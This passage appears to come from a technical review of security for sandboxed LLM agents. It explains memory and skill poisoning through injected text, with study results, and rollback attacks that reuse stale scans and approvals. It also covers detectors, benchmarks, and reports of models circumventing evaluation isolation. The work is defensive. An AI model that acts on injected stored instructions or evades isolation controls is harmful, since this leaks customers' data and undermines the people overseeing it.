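| Reserve each task's peak needs | 75 of 75 | 6,837 seconds |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 seconds |

Compared with running everything at once, ToolSched took only 4% less time but completed 11 more tasks. The paper also reports a 148% improvement in resource utilisation. That figure is probably too high, because the figures for unscheduled execution leave out the resources used by failed tasks. The paper doesn't yet include the promised statistics from repeated runs.

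Choi and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which limited the number of running tool calls to the number of processor cores, and got a different result. Answering questions from the search index became 3.2 times faster, but software repair became 2.8 times slower. Their rule counted a quick file listing the same as a long test, whereas ToolSched lets small commands go ahead of large ones that don't fit. They also used a machine with 216 GB of memory, while Zou and colleagues tested ToolSched where memory was scarce. A queue is therefore likely to help only if it controls the resource that is running out.

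Another approach is to slow programs while they run. Zheng and colleagues' prototype, AgentCgroup, delays memory requests from less important agents when memory is short. They replayed three recorded tasks that needed about 1,233 MB in 1,100 MB of memory. The kernel killed one task when there were no delays, but all three finished when AgentCgroup delayed requests.

### Sharing a container between users

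LLM-in-Sandbox's single image saves storage without mixing users' data, because each container keeps its own changes. Sharing a running container also saves memory, but it puts several users' work inside the same isolation boundary.

Sreenivasa simulated 1,000 simultaneous conversations, using data from the customer-service agents. With a separate environment for each conversation, the simulation needed 1,008 environments and 514 GB of memory. When up to 64 conversations shared an environment, it needed 17 environments and 18.5 GB. Sharing added at most 40 milliseconds to 99% of steps. Processor use was low because the agents spent almost all their time waiting for the model.

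The memory figures assume 0.5 GB for each environment and 10 MB for each conversation. The benchmark ran the agents' tools outside these environments, so the result doesn't apply to coding agents whose tests may suddenly need several gigabytes. Sreenivasa works for Amazon, which runs the hosting service in the study, but did this research independently.

Agents that share a process share its memory, so a bug may expose one user's conversation to another, and a crash interrupts them all. Separate processes in one container are safer, but those running under the same account can usually read each other's files. If the billing agent shared a container with an agent that answers customers' questions, an email that hijacked the second agent could lead it to read the billing repository and any saved customer records. The container could protect the host perfectly and still not prevent this, because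 both agents would be inside it.

Whether to share a tool depends on what users can do with it. Choi and colleagues' search tool accepts a question and returns passages from a common collection, so users have no shell to look for other people's files. Sharing it also saves a lot of memory, since their 216 GB machine could hold only two copies of the index. Their coding tools include a shell, so each request has its own container. Combining these containers would save little, because most use less than 100 MB on average and each agent's tests would still need their own memory. The retailer could likewise share a large postcode index between its agents and keep their shells separate.

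Closing unused sandboxes saves memory without weakening separation. The conversations in Sreenivasa's study lasted 33 seconds on average, but Amazon's service keeps a sandbox open for another 15 minutes by default unless the client closes it. In the simulation, letting every sandbox time out required 28 times as many sandboxes open at once as closing each one promptly.

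## How persistent state changes a security claim

A tester would probably examine the billing agent in a fresh container with an empty conversation. By Thursday, the deployed agent has read four days of mail, written notes for itself and perhaps returned to an earlier checkpoint. Text that an outsider sent on Monday may have got into those notes, and the agent may act on it while handling an ordinary request from the developer. A security claim that was true on Monday can therefore be false by Thursday, even though nobody has changed the container's settings.

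A security claim about a reused container has to state what the container and the agent's memory contained at the start. The adversaries in its threat model also have to include everyone whose text the agent has read since the container and memory were last cleared.

### Taint over repeated tasks

State is tainted if it contains hostile content that could influence a later task. Suppose the retailer keeps the same container and notes for a long series of tasks, and each task independently brings in lasting hostile content with probability p. The state is clean after k tasks only if every one of them was clean, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of taint is therefore:

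```
P(tainted after k tasks) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p = 0.01, this is about 39% after 50 tasks. If the retailer resets all state after every ten tasks, the chance never exceeds about 10%. The same formula gives the number of tasks that an earlier task could affect:

| Reset | Highest chance of taint in 50 tasks | Expected number of tasks that start with tainted state |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 39% | 10.5 |
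| After every 10 tasks | 10% | 2.2 |
| After every task | 1% | 0 |

A reset limits how long hostile content stays in the state but not how often it arrives. Under all three policies, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 tasks brings in hostile content, which can still do harm during that task. The tasks are also unlikely to be independent. If they all read the same mailbox, a hostile message left there can taint the state again right after a reset.

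Tainted state causes harm only if the agent later acts on it, so the retailer also needs to know how often that happens.

### Storing hostile content and acting on it

Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of notes that they can use in later sessions. Some also save skills, which are written procedures for tasks they expect to repeat. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which outside text can get into these stores:

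- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent complies.
- The agent has standing instructions to save useful information and judges the text to be useful.
- The harness summarises a long conversation into memory, including the hostile part.
- The agent turns a completed task into a skill, including a step that came from the hostile text.

Only the first of these requires anything that looks like a command. A document that describes a false company procedure can get into memory simply because it seems worth remembering.

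Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the hostile content was in memory. They then started a new session with a related request and checked whether the content affected the agent. OpenClaw stored the content in 34% of cases, and it affected the later session in 17% of those. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

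Hermes and OpenClaw used the same model, so the difference comes from the agents' design. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. The mechanism is plausible, but two agents are not much evidence for a general rule.

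Some models store an instruction without acting on it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured storing and acting separately in 29 hosted models. Each run had four sessions, and the harness cleared the conversation between them. In the first, the agent had to save any compliance rules it found in a document store. One document contained a false rule that outgoing mail must be copied to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the last session the user asked for a draft of a status email.

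Seven models sent mail to the outside address in at least 9 of 10 runs, and another 11 did so in some runs. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 sent mail there in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10. Eight models never did. They mostly either didn't store the address or stored it as part of a security warning. The request to save compliance rules probably made storage more common than it would be in ordinary work.

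The other three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually stored the address but never sent mail to it in 40 runs each. They sent almost no mail at all, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the email's content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 included the outside address in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku in 6. A test that never gives the agent a reason to use a tool is therefore weak evidence of whether it would follow a stored instruction about that tool.

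In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) treat retrieval as a separate step between storing a memory and acting on it, because a memory has no effect until the system retrieves it. They hid text in documents to make six models save false memories about the user. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories meant to influence its later use of tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. In new conversations, a separate program retrieved such memories for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. Once retrieved, the memories influenced the models' actions in 60–89% of the related tasks.

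Sonnet was the least affected at this last step, but a retrieved memory still influenced it in 60% of the related tasks. Its overall risk is low mainly because it refuses to store the memory. Across the six models, the whole attack succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks that involved tools. These rates depend on skilled wording, which Pulipaka and colleagues refined automatically over many attempts. With an older attack that used a fake product review, GPT-5.5 saved only 2.5% of the false memories meant to influence tool use.

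### Conversations, memories and skills

Stored content can take effect through a continuing conversation as well as through memories and skills. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these three routes using 1,896 test cases, seven models and simulated tools. In each case, the agent encountered hostile content during one request and then received a harmless second request. For comparison, the study included attacks that had to succeed within a single request. The table shows the average success rate across the models.

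| Hostile content | Single request | Conversation | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to act later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for a missing detail, then act | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Resistance to hostile instructions within a single request did not predict resistance later. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed such instructions in 6.2% of single-request cases but in 92.6% of cases where they had become part of a skill. Some of the difference between conversations, memories and skills may be due to wording, because Li and colleagues used a different text template for each.

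False facts were the most effective overall. In one case, the user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to delete a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the correct tool, but the product number came from the attacker, so it deleted the wrong product. A rule limiting which tools the agent may call would not have prevented this. The billing agent could similarly update the wrong customer's address if its notes contained a false customer number.

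Li and colleagues found that hostile content in a conversation became less effective as more requests followed. When they extended the conversation to 20 requests, the success rate for false facts fell from 62.7% to 40.7%. When the hostile content was in skills, the rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

An attack that fails at first may succeed later. Li and colleagues took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a hostile instruction to memory without acting on it, and sent one more request in a new session. This raised the success rate among saved instructions from 41.0% to 85.6%. Starting a new conversation therefore does not remove the risk if the memory survives. For instructions saved in skills, the extra request made almost no difference.

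The simulated tools could have made the attacks easier, so Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in OpenCode, a coding agent, with real file, database and web operations in isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Defences and their cost to useful memory

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories on the instructions of outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically refined the wording of such a warning. With the refined warning, models stored false memories about preferences and behaviour in 0% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model. But when the attacker adapted to the warning, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero. The warning did not stop any model from saving what the user directly asked it to remember. That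 result doesn't cover cases where an agent takes useful notes from documents on its own initiative, as the billing agent needs to do all week.

Detectors have a more obvious drawback because they can reject harmless inputs. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of hostile inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of the hostile inputs with explicit signs of an attack, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Another detector, CommandSans, caught 52% of hostile inputs and wrongly flagged 45% of harmless ones. If the retailer used CommandSans to decide what the billing agent may remember, the agent could lose nearly half of its useful information. Retraining or adapting the detectors helped little, since nothing in the wording distinguishes a well-written false policy from a true one.

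Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 31.8% of cases. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 21.4%, and a filter on tool results reduced it to 19.8%. The most effective defence also checked each proposed change to memory or skills before the agent could save it, which reduced the rate to 16.4%.

Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models, chosen because they had carried out the attack in earlier trials. Two defences checked only the user's request, not the hostile document. Two others checked the document but failed to identify it as hostile, although more capable models did when Leong tried them as judges. Stricter instructions helped only one model, and that model behaved inconsistently without the defence in later tests.

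The sixth defence removed the tool that reads stored memories, which completely prevented the attack in eight of the nine models. But Leong didn't measure how much this harmed tasks that require memory, and one model, after failing to read its notes, didn't start the requested email in any of its 40 runs. In a separate test, three other models bypassed the defence in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs by finding the hostile document again and reading the instruction there. Clearing an agent's memory is therefore not enough if the agent can still access the source.

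Leong also tried a filter that keeps the memory tool but removes forwarding instructions and any email addresses that the user hasn't mentioned in the current message. On three models, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. An attacker could evade the filter by disguising the address. The filter would also remove legitimate addresses, such as the accounts department's, unless the developer repeated them in each request.

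### Execution continuity after a rollback

Persistent state can also invalidate a security claim when none of the stored content is false, because restoring a checkpoint can combine states that never existed together. Wu and colleagues call the result a recovered configuration. In simplified notation, for a checkpoint made at time c and restored at time r:

```
X = (S(c), R, W(r))
```

S(c) is the restored state, R is the agent's state outside the recovery boundary, and W(r) is the outside world at the time of the restore.

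Suppose the billing repository contains a package with hidden code that copies customer records to an outside server. The harness saves the files. The agent then removes the package and runs a security scan, which adds "security scan passed" to the conversation. A later step fails, so the developer restores the saved files, including the malicious package, but keeps the conversation. The passing result is true of the cleaned files, but the entry doesn't identify which version was scanned. The agent may therefore skip a new scan and release files that never passed one.

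Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. After a restore, the facts, decisions and permissions that matter for security must still fit together as they would in a valid run without a rollback. They identify five conditions that can break it:

- **Incomplete internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something that later work depends on. In the scan example, it covers the files but not the conversation.
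- **Inconsistent checkpoint state.** The restored components come from different moments. For example, the conversation includes a successful test, but the files date from before the repair that the agent tested.
- **External state mismatch.** The restored state relies on an outside fact that has changed. A saved list of colleagues who may receive customer data could include someone who has since left the company.
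- **Unbound nondeterministic replay.** A repeated step has a different result, but an approval or check from the first attempt still applies. If a test examines a random sample of the code, an attacker who can cause repeated rollbacks may eventually get a sample that misses the fault.
- **Unrecorded external effects.** An action has taken effect, but the restored state has no record of it. The agent might request a second password for a service and leave the first one valid, with nobody keeping track of it.

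### Three demonstrated consequences

Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit these conditions by influencing an instruction file, a tool or an outside service, and causing an error that leads someone to restore a checkpoint. The attacker does not need to alter a checkpoint or forge an approval.

In the first demonstration, which used Hermes and resembled the scan example, the agent released a repository containing malicious code, relying on a scan of the cleaned version. The attack depended on the user choosing a checkpoint from before the cleaning and on the workflow not requiring another scan.

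In an attack on Cline, a forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox was applied to a real one. The mail service applied each command to whichever mailbox was active. Restoring the agent's task history brought back the pending command but did not change the active mailbox. The attack would fail if the command had to specify its mailbox.

The third demonstration produced two payments from a single approval in LangGraph. One step both made the payment and fetched the receipt, and LangGraph saved its progress only after the whole step. The payment succeeded, but an attacker-controlled service withheld the receipt, so LangGraph repeated the step.

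### How often the conditions occur

To measure how common the conditions are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution and checked for each condition. Adding up their counts for LangGraph and CrewAI (framework state), Hermes and Cline (workspace state) and E2B (operating-system state) gives these rates:

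| Condition | Framework state | Workspace state | Operating-system state | All executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 90.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | 0% | 70.5% | 0% | 28.2% |
| External state mismatch | 14.3% | 6.3% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | 72.6% | 71.3% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effects | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

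E2B's snapshots of the whole sandbox avoided both internal problems, but a developer could reintroduce them by keeping the harness outside the sandbox. Even with a complete snapshot, repeating a step may produce a different result.

Wu and colleagues counted a change as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. This includes many ordinary errors, so the rates do not measure how often an attack would succeed. They built attacks for a sample of 30 findings, and all 30 worked, but these attacks assumed that the agent was already following a malicious skill. The systems also save checkpoints at different times, so the table does not rank them by security. The rate of unrecorded external effects is low because few of the benchmark tasks involve outside services. The billing agent sends mail and changes customer records, so its rate would probably be higher.

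### Labels that record where state came from

One response to hostile content is to attach a provenance label to everything the agent stores, showing its source and how far to trust it. The label has to stay attached when the agent summarises the content. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the loss of this information *provenance laundering*. For example, an agent might summarise a stranger's email as a neutral note that address lists go to a certain auditor, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

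The paper proposes a memory firewall that keeps each entry's source, trust level and history of changes outside the model's control. When the agent calls a tool, the firewall checks the source of each argument. The billing agent could then use an email from a customer to update that customer's address, but not to decide who receives a customer list.

Labels also need protection from tampering. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches them to memory entries so that they persist across sessions, and points out that without this protection, someone who can write to the memory store could relabel hostile entries as trusted.

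The hardest part is detecting which entries influenced an action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that hostile influence can survive rewording and reuse. A search for copied text will therefore miss some of it. The harness could treat everything the model writes after reading a stranger's email as untrusted, but that would include most of the billing agent's notes. A label also doesn't show whether an entry is true, since a trusted colleague can be mistaken or forward a hostile message.

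### New checks after a restore

The harness can fix the scan problem by storing a hash of the scanned files (a short value calculated from their contents) with the scan result. Before a release, it recalculates the hash and repeats the scan if the value has changed. An approval can likewise specify the exact command, recipient and amount the manager agreed to.

Facts about the outside world must be rechecked after every restore. The billing agent's harness would have to confirm that its permissions are still valid, that the colleagues on its mailing list still work there, and that the database still has the expected format. Vague wording makes this harder. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in agents' records whose meaning depended on circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. They recommend recording a specific time, version or account name instead.

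The harness can repeat only the checks someone has identified as necessary. Wu and colleagues found no system with a general way to recheck every outside fact a restored state depends on. A fact can also change between the check and the action. If a check is partly random, repeating it gives an attacker another chance to pass, so the harness should keep failed results where a rollback cannot erase them.

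### Identifiers for actions that must happen only once

An idempotency key lets a service recognise a repeated request, but this can fail after a rollback. If the model creates the key after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of it and creates a new one. *ACRFence* (2026) demonstrates the problem using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B. The agent carried out the same action twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one. The harness therefore has to keep the key and the action's result outside the recovery boundary, and return the recorded result when the agent retries the action.

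If a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and someone then restores the agent to its state just after the approval, the agent may treat the approval as unused. *ACRFence* requires that used credentials stay used after a restore, and approvals need the same rule.

If a harness fails between acting and saving its state, recovery can go wrong whichever step comes first. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the save came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Because they caused every failure at the worst possible moment, the results don't show how often this would happen in practice.

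Keys work only with services that recognise them, and many mail systems do not. The harness also has to decide whether a slightly different request is the same action. If the restored billing agent writes to the accounts department again in different words, the second message could be a repeat or a legitimate follow-up. Research offers little guidance so far. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined provide any rollback mechanism.

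### Resetting untrusted state and keeping reviewed work

Resetting everything after each task would prevent stored content from affecting later tasks, but the billing agent would lose its unfinished work. A selective reset keeps only what someone has reviewed or what a program can rebuild from a trusted source:

| State | At each reset |
|---|---|
| Code changes | Keep them after the developer has reviewed them |
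| List of converted batches | Rebuild it from the database |
| Installed packages | Reinstall them from a fixed list of versions |
| Notes on address formats | Keep short notes that the developer has approved |
| Skills written by the agent | Delete them unless the developer has reviewed every step |
| Conversation and running programs | Save a copy for investigation where the agent can't read it, then delete the originals |
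| Messages in the agent's mailbox | Remove the ones it has dealt with |

The last row matters because an agent that can still read a hostile message may store its contents again. If the agent has already written a false address to the customer database, the retailer has to find and correct it there.

The review is imperfect. Suppose the developer catches 90% of the hostile content, all of which is in material that the retailer wants to keep. The chance of new taint then falls from 1% to 0.1% per task, and the chance that the reviewed material is tainted after 50 tasks falls from 39% to about 5%. The developer is likely to catch less than 90% of false facts, because spotting a wrong customer number requires comparing it with the original record.

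## Testing a security claim about a sandboxed agent

The retailer specifies an adversary, a harm, a configuration and a period in its claims about the billing agent, so a tester knows what to attack and under what conditions. Published descriptions of agent systems seldom include all four. Readers who want to rely on such a description have to supply the missing parts and find out which of them the authors tested.

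### Three published claims

*AgentCPM-Explore* says that running each AgentDock tool in its own Docker container "ensures complete isolation across tools". According to the same passage, this lets tools use different versions of the same software and keeps one tool's failure from affecting the others or the host. In context, this is a claim about reliability, not security against an attacker. Reliability matters because the paper aims to train a small research agent with more than a hundred tools, and a broken tool could spoil the training data. The developers check each tool's interface and output and load-test the busiest services at 100 requests a second, but they list no test in which one tool attacks another. AgentDock also supports privileged containers, so the claim can't hold as a security claim for every container it runs.

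*AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Alibaba for building agents, with a sandbox that it says provides secure tool execution and "complete isolation". The main aim is convenience. A developer can call a sandboxed tool like an ordinary function and add MCP servers without preparing a secure environment for each. One code example runs a single command in a sandbox that the framework manages automatically. Another keeps the sandbox open, so a list created by one call is still there for the next. Calls in that mode are not isolated from each other, and anything a hostile file leaves behind in one call may affect later ones. The examples show how to use the sandbox, but the paper's description of it reports no attempt to attack it.

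Zhang and colleagues write that GrantBox's container prevents harmful side effects from reaching "the host system or other evaluations". They built GrantBox so that researchers could attack agents that use real tools, and a container that can be rebuilt quickly is useful for that. But some of GrantBox's MCP servers act on outside services, including Alibaba's cloud platform. If an agent deletes a cloud server during one evaluation, rebuilding the container does not restore the server, and the next evaluation may start without it.

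As security claims, the three would read roughly as follows. The papers leave much of the first four rows unstated.

| | AgentDock | AgentScope | GrantBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A malicious tool with no kernel exploit | Hostile code in the sandbox with no kernel exploit | An agent that follows injected instructions |
| Harm | Reading another tool's data or stopping it | Reading or changing files outside the sandbox | Damaging the host or affecting a later evaluation |
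| Configuration | One unprivileged container per tool, no shared mounts, and network rules that separate tools | A named type of sandbox with stated mounts and network rules | Test accounts for outside services, which testers reset along with the container |
| Period | Until someone updates the tool or changes its settings | One call, or the lifetime of a persistent sandbox | One evaluation, including the reset |
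| What the authors tested or showed | Interfaces, output and performance under load | Ordinary use, in code examples | How agents respond to injected instructions |
| What they assumed | The boundary between tools | The boundary around the sandbox | The container's boundary and the recovery of outside services |

### What different tests can show

A configuration check compares a running container's settings with those in the claim. For the billing agent, it would confirm that the container is unprivileged, has only one writable mount and can't reach the engine's control socket. The harness can run this check at every start, so it would catch a mount that someone added on the third day. But correct settings may still be inadequate. For example, the check would confirm that a list of forbidden commands was in place even if the list was easy to bypass. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security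 Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 such lists that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were open to bypass, depending on the type of bypass.

A boundary test runs a hostile program in the container to see whether it can reach something outside. The tester might put a marker file on the host, outside the mount, and check whether the program can read it. Because the test uses a program rather than an agent, the result doesn't depend on whether a model attempts the attack. Skilled outsiders can find flaws that a fixed set of checks would miss. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and the coding agent Cursor. The rules required an attack to cross a security boundary during ordinary use and excluded settings that turn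 off permission checks. A container that passes a boundary test may still have an unknown kernel flaw, and the test doesn't cover data that leaves through the mail tool.

Tests of tool misuse give the agent a realistic task and examine what it does with the tools it is allowed to use. Models don't always respond in the same way, so these tests produce rates. Suppose a tester sends the billing agent n independent hostile messages and none succeeds. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

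```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
```

If all 300 test messages fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an outsider who sent 100 similar messages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need about 5,840 failed attempts, with no successes, to lower the bound to a rate at which that chance is 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to messages like those in the test, and a real attacker could try something different.

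The prompt is part of the configuration being tested. Rashidi describes a benchmark of unrequested actions, such as extra changes an agent makes while completing a harmless task. When the researchers removed the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. If the retailer tests the billing agent with detailed instructions and a developer later shortens them, the results may no longer apply.

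In a test across several sessions, the tester introduces hostile content in one session and looks for its effects in a later one. Between the two, the tester must clear whatever the deployed system would clear and keep everything else. Leong's experiments showed that the later task must also call for the relevant tool.

In fault injection, the tester deliberately interrupts the system, for example by stopping the harness just after a payment or dropping a mail server's reply, and compares the outcome with that of an uninterrupted run. Rashidi reviews a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units, and its author reports that every rollback in his tests succeeded. Even if every rollback of the billing agent's files succeeded, the agent could still have sent an email twice.

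An agent that passes one kind of test can therefore still fail another. The billing agent could resist every hostile email and still run in a badly configured container. It could also pass every single-session test and then repeat a batch of address changes after a crash.

### Three benchmarks of agent behaviour

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in software projects that contained hidden hazards. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks, such as combining several policy files into a staff manual, after adding hostile content to the task. Zhang and colleagues used GrantBox to test whether injected instructions could make agents misuse real tools. All three studies mainly measured tool misuse.

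| | SABER | AgentS4D | GrantBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Software projects in Docker containers with simulated network services | Office files in containers with controlled web, mail and messaging services | 10 MCP servers with 122 tools in a container, some connected to real outside services |
| Tasks | 716 | 328 cases based on 76 tasks | 100 ordinary requests, each combined with 5 of 50 injected instructions |
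| Models | 13 | 5, each in 4 harnesses | 4, each in 2 modes |
| Main result | Harmful violations in 54.7% to 84.7% of effective runs, depending on the model | Unsafe behaviour in 68.0% of 6,560 runs | An average attack success rate of 84.8% |
| State kept between runs | None | None; memory lasts only for one run | Not stated; testers can reset the container |

The rates can't be used to rank the benchmarks or the models in them, because each study counts differently. SABER's "effective runs" exclude those in which a model caused no harm but failed the task or refused it unnecessarily. SABER's lowest rate, 54.7%, belongs to Claude Opus 4.6. Across all of that model's runs, about 47% were harmful and 31% completed the task safely. AgentS4D counts every run and sometimes counts an attempt as unsafe even if the environment blocked it. GrantBox's paper doesn't explain what counted as a successful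 attack. Every test also included a deliberate hazard, so none of the rates estimates how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

SABER is especially useful for testing the billing agent because most of SABER's tasks have no attacker. In 289 tasks, the project files or tool results contain malicious instructions. Another 186 offer the agent a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. The other 241 contain a warning that the agent has to find and understand, for example that a database is in live use. The average violation rates were 70.1% with malicious instructions, 68.3% with shortcuts and 82.5% with warnings. Even a perfect defence against injection would therefore leave many harmful runs, so the retailer would also need to give the agent a database account that can't reset the database.

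Hu and colleagues judged each run by its commands and their effects on the project, mainly using fixed rules. A language model could add violations the rules missed but could not remove any the rules found. To see whether the harness affected the results, they repeated 100 tasks with all 13 models in three different harnesses. The average violation rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%, although the models failed or refused unnecessarily about twice as often in two of the harnesses as in the third.

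The harness made more difference in AgentS4D, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved unsafely in 76.5% of runs with Claude Code and 89.9% with Codex. Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per combination of model and harness, so some of the difference may be chance, but the gap is a good reason to test the two together. They also found that 97% of the unsafe runs still produced the requested document. If the retailer checked only whether the billing agent had converted the addresses correctly, it could miss a copy of the customer list that the agent had sent elsewhere.

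In 37 AgentS4D cases, the hostile content is in a memory that the researchers load before the run. Agents behaved unsafely in 91.8% of these runs, excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs with no sign that the agent had read the content or defended against it. The corresponding rate for hostile MCP services was 62.3%, though the cases also differed in other ways. In another 25 cases, the attack is meant to make the agent save something harmful for later use. But each run starts in a fresh container, so the benchmark never follows content saved in one run to a later run in which an agent uses it. Starting fresh makes the runs comparable, which is the right choice for measuring separate behaviours, but it leaves out the kind of failure that could build up over the billing agent's five days.

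GrantBox shows that how an agent plans its work can affect its security. When agents chose each tool call after seeing the previous result, 90.6% of attacks succeeded. When agents wrote a complete plan first, 79.1% succeeded. GPT-5's rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2%, while DeepSeek-V3's rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without added defences, so the figures don't show how well a gateway with narrow permissions would have protected the same tools.

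### When the test environment is not isolated

SABER excludes attacks that compromise the host. AgentS4D excludes compromise of the host or the evaluation system, although some of its cases count an attempted escape as unsafe. GrantBox relies on its container to protect the host. These assumptions are reasonable in studies of how agents use their permissions, but under them a low violation rate would not show that the container was secure. AgentS4D's containers also keep their outbound internet access. Its tasks use invented data and controlled services and never direct the agent to a public website, but an agent that behaved unexpectedly could still contact one.

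OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during a model evaluation, the models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's models have also escaped a sandbox. A test environment therefore needs its own security claim. Before giving the billing agent hostile emails, the tester should confirm from inside the container that outside addresses are unreachable, and should record network traffic somewhere the agent can't alter. Rashidi describes a tool for this, SandboxEval, which checks a test system for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. The tester should also use invented customer records and test accounts, so that an isolation failure exposes nothing valuable.

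### Changes between a check and its use

A check can be correct and still fail to protect anything if the facts change before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose a manager approves an email with a list of faulty postcodes attached, and another program replaces the list with full customer records before the mail server reads the file. The approval was correct when the manager gave it, but the server sends records the manager didn't approve.

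Rashidi reviews a benchmark of 66 tasks for this kind of flaw. Combining three defences, including one that monitors the state the agent has checked, reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. The MCP server that changed its tool descriptions after installation exploited a similar gap, because users had approved the original descriptions. Rashidi found that papers on these flaws and on malicious MCP tools don't cite each other, even though checking again just before use could help with both.

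A second check shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Using the same copy of the data for the check and the action is safer. Sandlock's supervisor does this by connecting to the address it has just checked. The retailer's gateway could likewise read the attachment once and send the same copy it showed the manager. Each update to the customer database could include the record's version number, so that the database could reject the update if the customer had changed the record since the agent read it.

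Rashidi's review covers 39 papers from 2023 to 2026, sorted into 17 categories. Five papers are about isolation and six are about access control, but none of them compares the two on a shared benchmark. Developers therefore can't look up whether a stronger sandbox or narrower permissions would stop more of the same attacks. Rashidi suggests testing several systems of each kind against one set of attacks to see whether the two defences overlap or complement each other. The comparison would be most useful for attacks that either defence might stop, such as a malicious MCP server reading files it doesn't need.

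The finding is plausible, but the counts make the categories look more distinct than they are. The isolation papers include DeltaBox, which mainly makes rollback faster, and a system that lets a person take over from an agent. Neither is an obvious candidate for a comparison of defences. AgentBound is classed as access control, but it enforces permissions with containers. Rashidi acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive, that eight categories contain only one paper each, and that missing citations are indirect evidence of a gap. The review checked that the papers existed and were correctly described, but did not repeat their experiments.

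### Tests for the billing agent

The retailer needs several narrow claims, each with its own test. It should repeat a claim's test when someone changes the configuration the claim depends on. Each claim in the table applies to the five-day task.

| Claim | Required configuration | Suitable test | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile program in the agent's container cannot read host files outside the mount. | Patched host kernel, unprivileged container, one writable mount, no access to the engine's control socket | Check the live settings, then run a program that tries to read marker files on the host | The attacker has no exploit for an unknown flaw in the kernel or container engine |
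| A malicious database tool cannot read the repository or the mail password. | Separate containers, no shared mounts or passwords, network rules that separate the tools | Replace the tool with a test server that looks for markers in both places | The gateway is secure and gives each tool only its own credentials |
| An outsider who sends the agent email cannot cause customer records to leave the company. | Mail only to company addresses, no other route out of the container or through another tool | Send varied and adaptive hostile messages, using invented customer records | The test messages are as good as a real attacker's, and no company mailbox forwards mail outside |
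| Instructions in Monday's email cannot change which records the agent updates on Thursday. | Reviewed notes, no unreviewed skills, old messages removed from the mailbox | Introduce false instructions in one session and give the agent a related task in a later one | The reviewer recognises false facts as well as obvious commands |
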